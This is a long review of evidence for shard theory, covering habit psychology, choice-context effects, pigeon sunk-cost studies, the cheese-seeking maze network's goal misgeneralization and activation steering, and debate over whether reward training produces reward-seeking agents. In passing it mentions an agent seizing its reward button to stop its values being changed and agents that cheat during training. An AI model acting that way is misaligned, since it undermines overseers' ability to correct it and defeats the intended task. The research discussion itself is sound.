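This evidence depends on people reporting their own habits correctly, and they may not. In *Illusory Feelings, Elusive Habits*, Mazar and Wood (2022) studied helping among 809 adults online and daily coffee drinking among 112 American students. Habit strength accounted for what people did at least as well as inner states such as mood, but participants explained their behaviour mostly by their inner states. If that is typical, diaries may underestimate habit. Asking people why they did things would also be an unreliable way to work out their utility functions, because they will often name a desire to explain something they did out of habit.

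### Cues that add a push

Psychologists use a procedure called Pavlovian-to-instrumental transfer, which comes close to changing the cues while keeping the outcome the same. For example, a person learns that one picture goes with crisps and another with chocolate, and separately that one key earns crisps and the other earns chocolate. When the crisps picture then appears, she tends to press the crisps key more, although the picture doesn't make that key any more likely to produce crisps.

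This result is hard to explain with fixed utilities for crisps and chocolate, but a crisp shard would produce it. It also involves a learned cue, unlike most demonstrations of context effects in choice. But the person learned the connection between the picture and the crisps without having to do anything, so reward wasn't strengthening an action in the picture's presence. A shard theorist would have to say that the picture reminds the person of crisps, and that this thought activates a shard that reward had already built.

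Eder and Dignath (2019), in *Expected Value of Control and the Motivational Control of Habitual Action*, reviewed how a cue's influence on behaviour changes when the outcome loses value. Weak devaluation, such as letting people eat their fill of one food, leaves that influence intact, but strong and complete devaluation substantially disrupts it. An experiment that finds no effect of devaluation may therefore not have devalued the outcome enough, which is a reason for caution about many claims of habit.

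Eder and Dignath then ask how people restrain a habit once its outcome is no longer worth having. They prefer the theory that people exert control when its expected value justifies the effort. The alternative is that a deliberate system steps in when necessary, but then something must decide when it is necessary, and that would need its own controller. If Eder and Dignath are right, people have context-triggered tendencies, but a calculation much like expected utility determines whether they act on them.

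There is also some evidence that cues influence people because of past reward. An essay on the AI Alignment Forum, *shard theory is it true for humans*, describes a 2016 experiment in which people searched for coloured circles, some of which earned them money. Later, the colours that had earned money captured their attention immediately, and did so more strongly in people who released more dopamine, a chemical involved in the brain's response to reward. Nobody is born with a preference for the particular colours an experimenter picks, so the effect must be learned. The result connects cues to past reward more directly than the diary studies do, but it shows an effect on attention, which falls short of showing that reward creates values.

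### Choices that depend on the menu

Behavioural economists often say that people construct their preferences, weighing up the considerations only when asked to choose rather than consulting a finished ranking. The situation affects how much weight each consideration gets. Shard theory is better seen as complementary to this idea, because it is partly a hypothesis about where context-sensitive preferences come from. One reader of the original shard theory essay instead thought it had rederived the idea from first principles.

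The best-known evidence for constructed preferences comes from adding an option that the person doesn't choose. Spektor, Bhatia and Gluth, in *The elusiveness of context effects in decision making*, use the example of two bikes, one light and expensive, the other heavy and cheap. In the attraction effect, adding a bike that is clearly worse than the light one, but not clearly worse than the heavy one, makes people more likely to choose the light one. In the compromise effect, adding an extreme option makes one of the original bikes look like a sensible middle choice. In the similarity effect, adding an option that closely resembles one bike takes choices away from it, which makes the other bike the more popular of the original two.

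If each bike had a fixed utility, the extra bike wouldn't change which of the original two a person prefers. Srivastava and Schrater argue in *Rational inference of relative preferences* that such changes can still be rational. They start with a puzzle from Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa. A diner offered salmon or steak chooses salmon, then switches to steak when the waiter mentions that the restaurant also has frog legs. The diner had assumed that a restaurant with such a short menu would burn a steak, but he infers from the frog legs that it probably has a good chef.

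In their model, the diner's experience gives salmon a desirability of 0.7 and steak 0.3 in cheap restaurants, and the reverse in good ones. If p is the probability that this restaurant is cheap, then

salmon = 0.7p + 0.3(1 − p)
steak = 0.3p + 0.7(1 − p)

When the diner is sure the place is cheap, salmon scores 0.7 and steak 0.3. If the frog legs lower the probability that it is cheap to 0.2, salmon falls to 0.38 and steak rises to 0.62. He switches to steak because he has learned something about the chef.

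Srivastava and Schrater conclude that decision theory has to give up absolute utilities, but their example doesn't require that. They are right that no fixed number for "steak" fits both choices, but fixed numbers for "steak from a good chef" and "steak from a bad chef" do, and the two equations have the form of expected utilities over those outcomes. The example is therefore a defence of the utility account. It also suggests a test, since the frog legs should make no difference to a diner who already knows how good the chef is.

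They extend the approach to the other effects, and in some cases it is plausible that people learn something about the other options from an extra one. But the approach can't explain the results that Spektor and colleagues collected, in which the effects depended on the layout of a table, because people can't learn anything about the quality of a bike from the layout. In several studies, researchers showed people the same options in a table. When each option had its own row, attraction and compromise effects appeared and the similarity effect reversed. When each option had its own column, the similarity effect appeared, the compromise effect reversed and the attraction effect almost vanished.

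Neither version of the utility account predicted this, and neither did shard theory. There are also reasons to doubt that shards cause these effects. Researchers have reported context effects in frogs, honey bees and even slime moulds. Slime moulds have no brain, so a history of rewarded thoughts can't explain their choices. Shard theory is about what people learn from experience, so it ought to do best when people learn about the options by trying them out. In those cases, though, the attraction effect weakens, disappears or reverses, and the compromise effect reverses. Both effects are most reliable when people read exact numbers.

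The effects of time support the same conclusion. Attraction and compromise effects grow stronger when experimenters allow more time, although one might expect careful thought to correct the influence of context. With a limit of 1.5 seconds and options that are hard to read, the attraction effect almost disappears. When people decide in their own time, their fastest choices even show a reversed attraction effect. So the attraction effect seems to come from the way people compare options while deliberating, rather than from a trigger that acts as soon as they see an option.

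Researchers also disagree about whether the brain gives each option a value that doesn't depend on the other options. Those who study choices between snacks usually assume that the brain combines everything about a snack into a single number and then compares the numbers. One study found that people picked the best snack in a set less often the better the worst one was, which suggested that the numbers depend on one another. An attempt to replicate this result failed, and a similar experiment found the reverse. Spektor and colleagues consider the question unsettled. The snack experiments so far aren't clear evidence against single values, but they don't show that the brain stores such values either.

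### Shard theory's own examples

Pope and Turner conjecture that many biases are by-products of how people learn. They hope to explain particular biases by asking which shards are active and which past rewards strengthened those shards.

Some people would rather have $500 today than $505 tomorrow, but would wait the extra day if both payments were a month away. According to shard theory, the prospect of money now activates shards that the prospect of money next month does not. The standard economic model, in which a person discounts the future by the same percentage every day, can't produce both choices. Someone who prefers the $500 today must discount by more than about 1 per cent a day, and at that rate she should take the earlier payment next month too. She should also value $100 in a year's time at less than $3 today.

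But a small change to the discounting formula solves the problem without any shards. Suppose she divides an amount by 1 + kD, where D is the delay in days and k is 0.012. Tomorrow's $505 is then worth about $499 to her today, so she takes the $500. With the same k and delays of 30 and 31 days, the two payments are worth about $367.60 and $368.10, so she waits. To do better than this formula, a shard theorist would have to predict something it doesn't, for example that she will be less patient when the experimenter puts the cash on the table than when he promises to transfer the same sum on the same day.

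Shard theory explains altruism towards people nearby in a similar way. A child who helps or pleases someone usually does it face to face. In CHAI's example, the friend's visible smile triggers the reward. The resulting shard should respond more to a person in front of her than to a statistic about people abroad. This fits the observation that people give up a good deal for others but spend little effort on making their help effective, which would be odd if they were maximizing the welfare of others. Other explanations fit the observation equally well, though. Evolution might have made people care more about those near them, or a person's utility function might give her neighbours more weight. Shard theory would gain support if people's generosity varied with their histories, for instance if people who had mostly received thanks by letter were more generous at a distance.

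The detour around the sweets aisle has somewhat better support. If habits are tied to the places where they formed, as they are in Bouton's rats, then avoiding the aisle should work. A shopper who knew this would have reason to take the detour whether or not shards produced her decisions, so the detour doesn't show that one shard is steering her away from another.

### Pigeons and sunk costs

People often continue with a failing project because of what they have already spent on it, although the money is gone whatever they do next. This is the sunk cost fallacy. Pigeons make the same mistake, which suggests that people don't make it only because adults praised them as children for finishing what they started and scolded them for wasting things.

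*Macphail (1987) Revisited* describes an experiment in which a pigeon had to peck a key for food. Half the time, 10 pecks were enough. Otherwise it took 40, 80 or 160, with the larger numbers less likely. The pigeon could peck a second key at any point to start a new trial. After 10 pecks without food, it needed at least 30 more to get food in that trial. If it started again, and always gave up after 10 pecks, it would need about 22 on average, including pecks on the second key, so it should always have given up after 10.

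*Comparative Cognition Research Demonstrates the Similarity between Humans and Other Animals* reports a simpler version. Pigeons learned that food took 30 pecks when a green light was on and 10 when a red one was. When the experimenter let them switch after, say, 10 pecks at the green light, they generally made the remaining 20 pecks rather than switching to red for 10.

This rules out human culture as the only source of the fallacy, but reinforcement could still explain it. During training, a pigeon that kept pecking at the green light always got food in the end, so reward may have taught it to persist. Fujimaki and Sakagami (2016) tested this in *Experience that Much Work Produces Many Reinforcers Makes the Sunk Cost Fallacy*. They trained pigeons with coloured lights so that work on the more demanding option sometimes led to food, while work on the less demanding one never did. They attribute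 the fallacy to this kind of experience, but call the test preliminary.

Shard theory needs experiments like theirs, in which the researchers first controlled the history of reward and then looked for the bias it should produce. If pigeons with different histories reliably showed different degrees of the fallacy, this would support a reinforcement account over one in which the fallacy is inborn. Even then, the birds might not need a shard that cared about finishing, because a simple tendency to keep doing what has recently been rewarded might be enough to explain the result.

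Comparable experiments on people are much harder, since nobody can control a person's rewards from birth. One defender of shard theory said the best way to falsify it was to attack its assumptions, for example by showing that the brain doesn't do reinforcement learning. He pointed out that present shards depend sensitively on past rewards, so the theory allows for a great variety of values. This means most of the human evidence can only be consistent with the theory, not confirm it. The brain could do reinforcement learning even if the rest of the theory were false.

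### Influence from the top down

*shard theory is it true for humans* compares the theory with what psychologists know about learning, and concludes that it describes conditioning well but leaves out much else. Its main objection concerns attention. Things that are bright or sudden or have been rewarding grab people's attention from the bottom up, but people also direct their attention from the top down, according to their goals. Researchers have found separate brain networks for the two. A student can decide to concentrate on a dull lecture, and the smell of smoke can interrupt her. A dieter can reach for juice and then stop herself. According to the essay, a theory that omits conscious thought is incomplete, because conscious thought connects experiences from different situations and makes a person more coherent.

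Part of this objection fails, because thoughts can activate shards too. Pope and Turner would say that the dieter's thought about her health activates a health shard, which bids against the juice. But this reply doesn't explain why she had that thought when she needed it. Shard theory explains the interruption if past reward trained her to have the thought. But if she can hold a goal in mind and apply it to situations unlike any in which it has been rewarded, she is using something more general than a context-triggered habit of thought. The rats' goal-directed behaviour in an unfamiliar box suggests that even simple animals can do this a little.

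The essay describes conscious thought as only occasionally interfering with behaviour that conditioning mostly drives. If a plan to be healthy could reliably defeat a craving, few people would struggle with diets. This account is closer to shard theory than the essay's criticism of the theory suggests.

It also questions the claim in Chan's summary of the theory that most shards concern things in the world model. People can be conditioned to want something without having a concept of it, and they can form a concept without any conditioning. The child may reach for the juice box by reflex and never develop the thought "I like juice". Some context-triggered influences would then have no target that a forecaster could name.

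The essay's points about imitation are harder for shard theorists to answer. Babies copy other people from very early on, and people learn a great deal from what others do and tell them. The essay argues that most of the concepts behind people's long-term plans are learned this way. A girl may refuse a wild mushroom because her mother said it was poisonous, without ever having eaten one or seen anyone fall ill. Shard theorists can say that her world model now predicts illness and that older shards bid against eating it. This explanation works because she already wanted to avoid being ill. It works less well for a teenager who reads about an unfamiliar cause and starts to care about it. A shard theorist would have to find the earlier rewards that made her care, perhaps for kindness or for agreeing with people she admired. The explanation would count as a prediction only if the theorist identified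 those rewards before she joined the cause.

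## Evidence from small trained networks

Researchers can choose every reward a small neural network receives, record every move it makes and change its internal numbers while it runs. The most detailed study of shard theory in such a network concerns an agent, drawn as a mouse looking for cheese, that moves through on-screen mazes.

Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained the agent for *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. The mazes ranged from 3 by 3 squares to 25 by 25 and had no loops, so only one direct path joined any two squares. The mouse started at the bottom left. Reaching the cheese earned a reward of 10 and ended the episode. At every step the network received a picture of the whole maze and gave a probability for moving in each of the four directions and for staying put. It had no memory of earlier steps. After 200 million steps of training, it reached the cheese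 almost every time.

During training, the cheese was always in the top-right 5 by 5 squares. When the researchers later put it anywhere in the maze, the mouse sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the top right. The mouse could still get through a maze, so this is a case of goal misgeneralization. Getting stuck in dead ends would have shown a lack of ability, which is usually less dangerous.

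Langosco and colleagues also trained a network with the cheese always in the top-right corner of the maze. Reaching the cheese and reaching the corner therefore earned the same reward, and the network learned to go to the corner. Someone who expects training to produce a single goal can easily explain this, since nothing in training distinguished the two goals.

The 5 by 5 case is harder to explain that way. Turner pointed out that a mouse that went to the corner and stopped would often miss the cheese, so going to the corner doesn't maximize the training reward. If training selected the goal that earned the most reward, the mouse should always look for cheese. A reader replied that nobody holds such a simple view, because it implies that training would nearly always select a network that memorized its mazes. Other rules would also have earned almost the full reward, such as "head for the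 top right, and take the cheese once it is near". That rule sounds like a pair of shards, although a programmer could write it in two lines of code.

### What predicts the mouse's choice

Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, asked whether the mouse chose between the cheese and the corner at random. They tested one of Langosco's networks, with 3.5 million parameters, in 10,000 new mazes. They kept the 5,239 mazes in which the cheese lay outside the training region and the mouse had to choose between the cheese and the corner at a fork, which they call the decision square. The mouse reached the cheese in 71.4 per cent of these, so always guessing "cheese" would be right that often.

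The researchers then fitted a logistic regression, which multiplies each feature of a maze by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability that the mouse gets the cheese. With three distances as features, the regression was right on 82.4 per cent of the mazes they hadn't used to fit the weights, making over a third fewer errors than the observer.

| Feature of the maze | Weight | Accuracy without this feature |
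|---|---|---|
| Straight-line distance from the cheese to the top-right square | −1.405 | 75.9% |
| Steps from the decision square to the cheese | −0.577 | 81.9% |
| Straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese | −0.516 | 81.7% |

All the weights are negative, so the mouse is less likely to get the cheese when any of these distances is longer. The distance from the cheese to the corner matters most. The team's earlier forum post, *Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network*, gives two examples. In one maze, the mouse goes four squares out of its way for cheese near the corner, but in another it won't go two squares out of its way for cheese that is further from the corner.

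Cheese on the other side of a wall may be two squares from the decision square in a straight line but thirty steps away on foot. A mouse that wanted cheese and disliked long walks should care only about the number of steps. But shard theory had led Turner to suspect that the straight-line distance would matter too, and before the project began he proposed checking this. In training, the mouse had usually been close to the cheese on the screen when it moved directly towards it, so a cheese shard might respond to this closeness.

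The regression seems to confirm this, but the two distances have a correlation of 0.886. When two features are strongly correlated, a regression can split the effect between them almost arbitrarily and may even give one the wrong sign. The team's first analysis included a fourth feature with a puzzling sign. In a follow-up post, Peli Grietzer and Alex Turner started again with eleven features and concluded that this fourth feature was a statistical artefact. Six of the eleven predicted the mouse's choice better than the baseline on their own. When they tried different combinations of these six, the three in the table almost always kept their signs, while the signs of the others often flipped.

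The straight-line distance to the cheese is still the least certain of the three. In a second batch of 10,000 runs, dropping it did not reduce accuracy. Peli and Alex therefore describe their evidence for it as weak, and Turner said he would no longer make it a headline result. They have better evidence that the number of steps matters. When they edited mazes by hand to lengthen the path without changing the straight-line distances, the mouse reliably became less likely to turn towards the cheese. Edits that changed only the straight-line distance were harder to make and had mixed results.

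Mini and colleagues also fitted the three features to 13 networks, whose training regions ranged from 3 by 3 to 15 by 15 squares. The number of steps and the distance from the cheese to the corner had negative weights in all 13. The weight on the straight-line distance to the cheese was negative in nine, zero in three and positive in one. The effect of straight-line distance best distinguishes shard theory from a simple utility function, but it has the least support of the three.

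The 13 networks offer a rough test of whether these influences reflect past reward. A network that found cheese all over a 15 by 15 region should be influenced less by how close the cheese is to the corner than one that only found it in a 3 by 3 region. The regression weights show no such trend. Their absolute values average about 1.6 for the six smallest regions and 1.7 for the six largest. This comparison therefore doesn't support shard theory's claim that reinforcement history determines what triggers a shard. It doesn't refute the theory either, since each regression used only about 550 mazes and Mini and colleagues warn against relying on the size of the weights.

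### Could a utility function produce the same choices?

A utility function that penalizes distance easily explains why the mouse is less likely to get cheese that is many steps away. The usual way to do this is to discount future rewards, so that a reward is worth a little less for each step the agent must take to reach it.

The same function poorly predicts how the corner affects the mouse's choices. Suppose the corner is worth 10 to the mouse, the cheese is worth 3, and each step of delay multiplies a value by 0.95. The cheese is four steps off the route, so fetching it delays the mouse's arrival at the corner by eight steps. If the corner is 20 steps away, going straight there is worth about 3.6, while fetching the cheese first is worth 2.4 for the cheese plus 2.4 for the corner, so the mouse should fetch the cheese. If the corner is only five steps away, going straight there is worth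 7.7 and fetching the cheese first is worth 7.6, so the mouse should leave the cheese. A mouse that followed this function would therefore make the detour when it is far from the corner and skip it when it is close, but the real mouse is more likely to take cheese that is close to the corner.

Peli and Alex suggest a utility function that might do better. On every turn, the mouse gets more value the closer it is to the corner. It gets a fixed bonus for reaching the cheese, discounts the future, and doesn't know that the cheese ends the episode. They doubt this function would predict the mouse's choices well, but they say it deserves a fair test, which they didn't run. The 82.4 per cent is therefore better than an observer who ignores the maze would achieve, but it doesn't show that a shard model predicts better than a good utility function.

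Even the straight-line effect, if it is real, could come from a mouse with fixed values that is bad at judging distances. The network has to estimate the length of a winding path from an image, and the straight-line distance is a good clue. A mouse that relied partly on this clue would be more likely to go for cheese that looked close, even if it valued cheese equally everywhere.

A better test would check whether the mouse changes goals partway through a maze. Peli and Alex suspect that its priorities shift as it moves. If a mouse with one utility function and ordinary discounting sets off for the cheese, it shouldn't turn back halfway unless it learns something new, and this mouse could see the whole maze from the start. Statistics about decision squares can't reveal such reversals because they cover only one choice per maze. A researcher would have to compare the network's preferred moves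 along the whole route and account for the randomness in how it picks them.

### Changing the network's activations

An activation is a number that a network computes on the way from its input to its output. About halfway through, the maze network has 128 channels, each a 16 by 16 grid of activations that roughly corresponds to a map of the maze. Mini and colleagues found 11 channels in which high activations marked the position of the cheese and moved when the cheese moved.

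The researchers tested these channels by running the network on one maze, copying the activations of the 11 channels, and inserting them while the network processed a second maze. If the channels encode only the cheese's position, the swap should change the mouse's behaviour when the cheese is in a different place in each maze, and have no effect when it is in the same place. Across 200 mazes, the swap changed the most probable action at the decision square 40 per cent of the time when the cheese was in a different place, and 11 per cent of the time when it was in the same place. The channels therefore mostly carry the cheese's position, but they also carry some other information.

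The researchers found a weaker result when they averaged the change in the mouse's action probabilities over every open square in 30 mazes and compared the 11 cheese channels with 11 others chosen at random.

| | Cheese in the same place | Cheese placed at random |
|---|---|---|
| The 11 cheese channels | 0.88% | 1.26% |
| 11 other channels | 0.60% | 0.54% |

Swapping the cheese channels disturbed the mouse more than swapping the other channels, even with the cheese in the same place. Turner had expected a clearer contrast if the cheese channels only encoded a location. The team may have picked channels that strongly affect behaviour in general, and an average over a whole maze can also hide a few big changes at important squares.

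In one experiment, Mini and colleagues changed just one of the 32,768 activations in this part of the network, setting a point in channel 55 to a high value. The mouse often walked to the corresponding place in the maze and ignored the real cheese. This worked best for places near the usual route to the top right. Turner guessed that in the largest mazes, changing about 11 activations would send the mouse towards the top left about half the time, but towards the bottom right only about 14 per cent of the time. Moving the actual cheese worked better than any of these edits, so other parts of the network must also track the cheese.

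The team could also make the mouse ignore the cheese. They ran the network on a maze with cheese and on the same maze without it, and took the difference between the two sets of activations. When they subtracted this "cheese vector" from the network's activations as the mouse moved, the median probability that it would turn towards the cheese at a decision square fell from 81 per cent to 3 per cent. They made a second vector from a maze altered so that the mouse could get further into the top-right corner. Adding it made the mouse more likely to go there. Subtracting the cheese vector while adding the corner vector produced both effects at once.

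A reader of *Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network* asked why channel 55 should count as part of the mouse's motivation, when it might only represent the mouse's belief about where the cheese is. Changing the address in a satnav will send a driver somewhere else, but the address isn't her reason for travelling. A mouse that maximized a utility function would also need to represent the cheese's location, and changing that representation would redirect it too. The experiments therefore may not show that the team found a cheese shard and a corner shard and adjusted each one separately.

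Turner answered that any motivation must consist of simpler parts that don't look like motivations on their own. Grietzer's reason was that different cheese channels seem to encourage the mouse to pursue cheese under slightly different conditions. That would be good evidence for subshards, but the team didn't yet understand how the rest of the network used the channels.

The cheese vector fits the reader's interpretation better. Subtracting it usually had the same effect as removing the cheese from the picture, and adding it did almost nothing. Adding it should have made the mouse keener if the vector represented how much the mouse wanted cheese, but would make little difference if it represented the presence of cheese at a certain place, since the mouse could already see the cheese. The vector also worked in other mazes only if their cheese was within about two squares of the original position.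 Even the corner vector might change what the mouse registers about the maze, since it came from a maze with a longer path into the corner.

These experiments show that researchers can find some of the information behind a network's choices and use it to change those choices. The experiments don't settle whether the network combines that information through competing shards or through a fixed utility function with one term for cheese and another for the corner.

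### What readers predicted

Turner asked other people to predict the results before he published them. In *Predictions for shard theory mechanistic interpretability results*, posted under his forum handle TurnTrout, he described the network and its training and promised to publish the findings whether or not they confirmed his hunches. In one question, he asked for the probability that the network had a single objective that it planned over, several goals that depended on context, or something stranger. Some readers answered in full.

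| Reader | Single objective | Several contextual goals | Something stranger |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 40% | 50% |
| B | 10% | 60% | 30% |
| C | 10% | 20% | 70% |
| D | 80% | 15% | 5% |

According to the TurnTrout discussion, Reader A had already talked to the team about its results. Reader D had been studying a similar network and may have answered after the results came out. Another reader gave a 0.5 per cent probability to a single objective and 99 per cent to something stranger. There are too few answers to show what AI researchers in general believed, but most of these readers already doubted that the network had a single objective, so the mixed behaviour wouldn't have surprised them. Only one thought that several contextual goals were the most likely answer.

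Several readers expected the mouse to head for the top right by default and go to the cheese when it was close. They reasoned from the training mazes and from what this kind of network learns easily. The result agrees with shard theory, but people could predict it without the theory.

The more specific predictions had mixed success. Reader A expected the straight-line distance to the cheese to matter but not the walking distance. The follow-up regressions support nearly the opposite. Another reader was 90 per cent confident that the mouse would be more likely to take cheese close to the top-right square, and this turned out to be the strongest effect. A third reader was 75 per cent confident that editing the network wouldn't reliably send the mouse to the top left or bottom right of very large mazes, where "reliably" meant in at least a third of mazes. If Turner's rough estimates are accurate,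 this prediction was wrong about the top left but correct about the bottom right.

### How far the cheese's influence reaches

A later study of the same network removed all the walls from a 15 by 15 maze. If the network had simply learned the goal of reaching the top-right corner, the mouse should have headed there from every square. It did so near the edges, but in the middle of the empty grid its preferred direction looked more or less arbitrary. "Go to the top right" is therefore only a rough description of what the network learned. Similarly, in some mazes in the original study, the mouse settled well below the corner.

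When the researcher added cheese, the mouse's preferred moves changed a lot near the cheese and hardly at all far from it. This might be because the network doesn't detect distant cheese. To check, the researcher trained probes, which are simple statistical models that predict a fact from a network's activations. The probes predicted whether the maze contained cheese regardless of the mouse's position, with perfect accuracy at most layers and about 90 per cent accuracy at the last one.

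The cheese also changed the activations in the later layers most when the mouse was next to it, and much less once the mouse was about four squares away diagonally. The network thus seems to detect the cheese from anywhere but respond to it mainly when the mouse is nearby, much as one would expect if closeness activated a cheese shard.

A utility function with steep discounting could also produce this pattern. Cheese many steps away would be worth almost nothing, even to a mouse that knew where it was. A probe can also find information that the network never uses, so the results don't show that the later layers decide when the cheese matters. The study had no walls, so a mouse close to the cheese on the screen was also close to it in steps. To separate the two accounts, a researcher would need to put a wall between the mouse and nearby cheese and see whether the cheese still affected the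 mouse's moves.

### Would a better agent have a single goal?

In the discussion under Peli and Alex's post, one critic thought the maze network was too weak to show how more intelligent agents make decisions. He predicted that as agents improved, treating them as pursuing a goal would become both simpler and more accurate than describing their shards, and that this would happen at or below human-level ability.

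Turner disagreed that the network was weak. It reached the cheese in nearly every training maze, and a network with a quarter as many channels in each layer had also learned to do this. The 15 by 15 training region covered many mazes entirely, yet even the network trained on that region sometimes went to the top right instead of the cheese. Turner was willing to bet that shards would also better predict the behaviour of more capable systems, including people.

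Another version of the objection is that the mouse's behaviour resulted from the training task. The cheese was always in the same part of the maze, so training did little to teach the mouse to look for it elsewhere. The critic predicted that if the training mazes had cheese at 25 random squares spread over the whole grid, the mouse would find it almost every time. Turner agreed that this might well produce a mouse that came closer to pursuing cheese everywhere.

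That concession narrows the disagreement. Both accounts allow for an agent that pursues cheese everywhere if its training rewarded it for finding cheese everywhere. A shard theorist would say that such a mouse had one strong shard that nearly every maze activated, and a single utility function would then predict its choices well. The accounts differ more on agents whose training left them with several goals mixed together.

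The critic also wanted to try DreamerV3, a reinforcement learning method that learns a world model and trains its policy on the model's predictions. He offered even odds that a medium-sized or larger version, trained on the original mazes, would get the cheese in more than 90 per cent of the test mazes. Turner said he would be somewhat surprised by more than 90 per cent and very surprised by more than 99. The experiment would test whether a more capable learner generalizes better from the same training. Even a perfect score wouldn't show that the agent maximized a utility function, because a single, always-active cheese shard would produce the same result. Researchers would learn more from the mazes where the agent failed, since they could check whether failure still depended on how far the cheese was from the corner.

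### Does planning count against shards?

The critic asked whether a larger network could learn an explicit pathfinding method, such as Dijkstra's algorithm, which explores outwards from the starting point to find the shortest route. Turner thought this was basically impossible without substantially changing the network's design, because a deep convolutional network, which processes a picture through many layers of local filters, can't easily represent a search. His claim is about that type of network, and a recurrent network, which carries information from one step to the next, could work on a plan over several steps.

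Turner also said that an agent made of shards can be very good at choosing actions for their consequences, which he distinguished from running a clear-cut search to maximize the same objective in every situation. A planner has to generate possible routes, predict where they lead and somehow rank them. Finding the first two processes in a network shows that it looks ahead, but not whether its ranking stays the same across contexts. Shard theory needs agents to plan, because in Pope and Turner's account of the baby, the juice shard bids for plans.

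Games such as chess or Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto marked squares, provide limited evidence about whether a network has a fixed objective or a group of cooperating shards. A network that planned its moves well in advance would be more than a collection of reflexes. But if it received reward only for winning or for solving the puzzle, every influence that training strengthened would tend to serve that end. A fixed objective and cooperating shards would then lead to the same moves in most positions.

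A sharper test would use an agent that had learned to plan for different rewards in different settings, such as keys in blue rooms and coins in red ones. The researcher would teach the agent that colour no longer affected what either object was worth, then place it in a new room containing both and vary only the wall colour. If the agent found an efficient route to the keys when the walls were blue and to the coins when they were red, it would be planning with priorities that depended on context. If it went for the same object each time, and found a new route when the researcher blocked its path, a single utility function over keys and coins would explain its behaviour better.

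## Whether training on reward produces agents that seek reward

The maze-solving mouse learned to pursue cheese and the top-right corner, both of which were correlated with its reward. It could hardly have learned to pursue the reward itself, because its network's only input was an image of the maze. Language models, by contrast, are trained on text about reinforcement learning and often recognize that a program will score their answers, so training could teach them to pursue a high score. A reward-seeker chooses actions because it expects reward for them, even where this conflicts with the intended task. If training usually produced reward-seekers, a utility function with reward as its only term would predict their behaviour, and a list of shards would be unnecessary.

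### Turner's argument

In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Turner defines a "reward optimizer" as an agent that gets a lot of reward and reliably prefers getting reward without doing the task to doing the task without getting reward. For example, a person who was a reward optimizer would choose the reward signal without the pizza over the pizza without the signal. The definition is based on the agent's choices and doesn't require it to represent reward internally.

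Turner starts from the fact that in a policy gradient method, reward only multiplies the change to the weights, as in the litter robot's update. He first wrote that reward strengthens the computations that led to it, but corrected this in November 2022 because it isn't true in general. The safer claim is that reward makes certain actions more probable in certain situations.

Averaging the robot's update over all the actions it might take shows what happens to an action it rarely tries. If each action's score is itself a weight, the expected change in the score of action a is

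α · π(a) · (R(a) − R̄)

Here π(a) is the probability that the robot takes the action, R(a) is the reward for it, and R̄ is the robot's current average reward. Suppose the robot could also press the trainer's button for a reward of 10, but has a one in a million chance of trying. With a step size of 1, and binning and dropping equally likely, the expected change is 0.25 for binning and about 0.00001 for pressing. The robot therefore bins more and more litter, and if it hasn't pressed the button by the time the probability of binning reaches 99 per cent, its chance of pressing has fallen to about one in five million.

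Reward can't directly strengthen a way of getting reward that the agent has never tried. But the untried action could still become more likely as a side effect of other training, because real networks share weights between actions.

Turner then imagines that the robot works out that pressing the button would make it press more in future. The robot cares about litter, so this gives it no reason to press. It also has a reason not to, because if it came to care about the button, it would leave litter on the floor. Turner thinks people usually avoid wireheading (directly stimulating their own reward system) for the same reason. Pope added that such a robot might still seize the button to stop anyone from changing its values, which an observer could easily mistake for reward-seeking.

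Some theorems guarantee that a learner will eventually maximize reward. For example, the value iteration algorithm stores a value for every state and repeatedly passes values back to neighbouring states, so an enormous reward on the other side of the world eventually affects what the agent does at home. Turner replies that such theorems assume far more thorough exploration than is possible in the real world, where an agent that tried every action would soon destroy itself.

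He still expected intelligent agents to have weaker, secondary values about reward, and he admitted that most people would probably choose the pleasure of pizza without the pizza over the pizza without the pleasure. In September 2023 he added a note that the essay addresses model-free policy gradient methods, such as PPO and REINFORCE. He has since said that the lesson applies more widely, although he had analysed only those methods.

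### Does varied training leave only reward?

Lawrence Chan, posting as LawrenceC, argued that more varied training should push agents towards reward. In a single task, many features correlate with reward, but each new kind of task breaks some of these correlations. An agent that has to clear litter, solve mazes and write sonnets can't do well by pursuing litter alone. As fewer features remain perfectly correlated with reward, training should favour agents that pursue a representation of reward over agents that pursue an imperfect substitute. Chan drew this intuition partly from research in which rebalancing the training data and training again removed many misleading correlations.

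Turner had already granted part of this in his essay. Thoughts about reward could be useful in every task, so training might strengthen them each time, while it would strengthen thoughts about litter only in tasks that involved litter.

But he objected to the step from "training selects for X" to "the agent pursues X". Evolution selected for reproductive success, but people don't primarily pursue it. Training also selects only on what an agent does during training. In the discussion under Chan's post, Turner compared this to hiring a dogsitter. An owner can reject a candidate who steals during the interview, but can't see what the sitter will do alone in the house.

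Turner also argued that agents do not maximize reward, even during training. He imagined that AlphaStar, a program that plays the video game StarCraft, could trigger a glitch worth a million points by performing 300 exact actions. Even if it had a 50 per cent chance of getting each action right, it would complete the whole sequence only about once in 2 × 10⁹⁰ attempts.

These replies show that selection doesn't guarantee a reward-seeker, but Chan had claimed only that reward-seeking was quite likely by default, though far from inevitable. A commenter pointed out that programmers also select, because they will change a training process that visibly produces agents that cheat. Turner gave a probability of about 60 per cent that agents would care to some degree about reward for its own sake, but only 2 to 5 per cent that they would base their decisions primarily on reward or something very close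 to it. So Chan and Turner disagree mostly about how much agents will care about reward.

A shard theorist can also reply that varied training rules out any single substitute for reward but still allows a collection of substitutes, each active in its own context. For example, an agent with separate influences that favour clearing litter, solving mazes and writing sonnets would earn full reward on all three tasks.

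With more tasks, though, this collection gets longer, and one general rule may be easier to learn. "Do whatever earns reward" is such a rule, but so is "do what the instructions ask", which earns just as much if the scoring is accurate. Training favours the first rule only when the scoring is wrong in ways the agent can predict. Chan's argument is therefore strongest for systems whose trainers often reward the wrong thing.

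### Learning to learn from reward

Other critics accept Turner's description of the update rule but say that it doesn't limit what the rule can produce. One gives the example of a network that chooses between two levers, where only the left one gives a reward. A simple network with no memory learns to pull the left lever, and keeps pulling it after the experimenter moves the reward to the right. A recurrent network that receives its past rewards as an input can learn a more flexible policy. When the reward moves, it pulls the wrong lever a few times and then switches, without any change to its weights.

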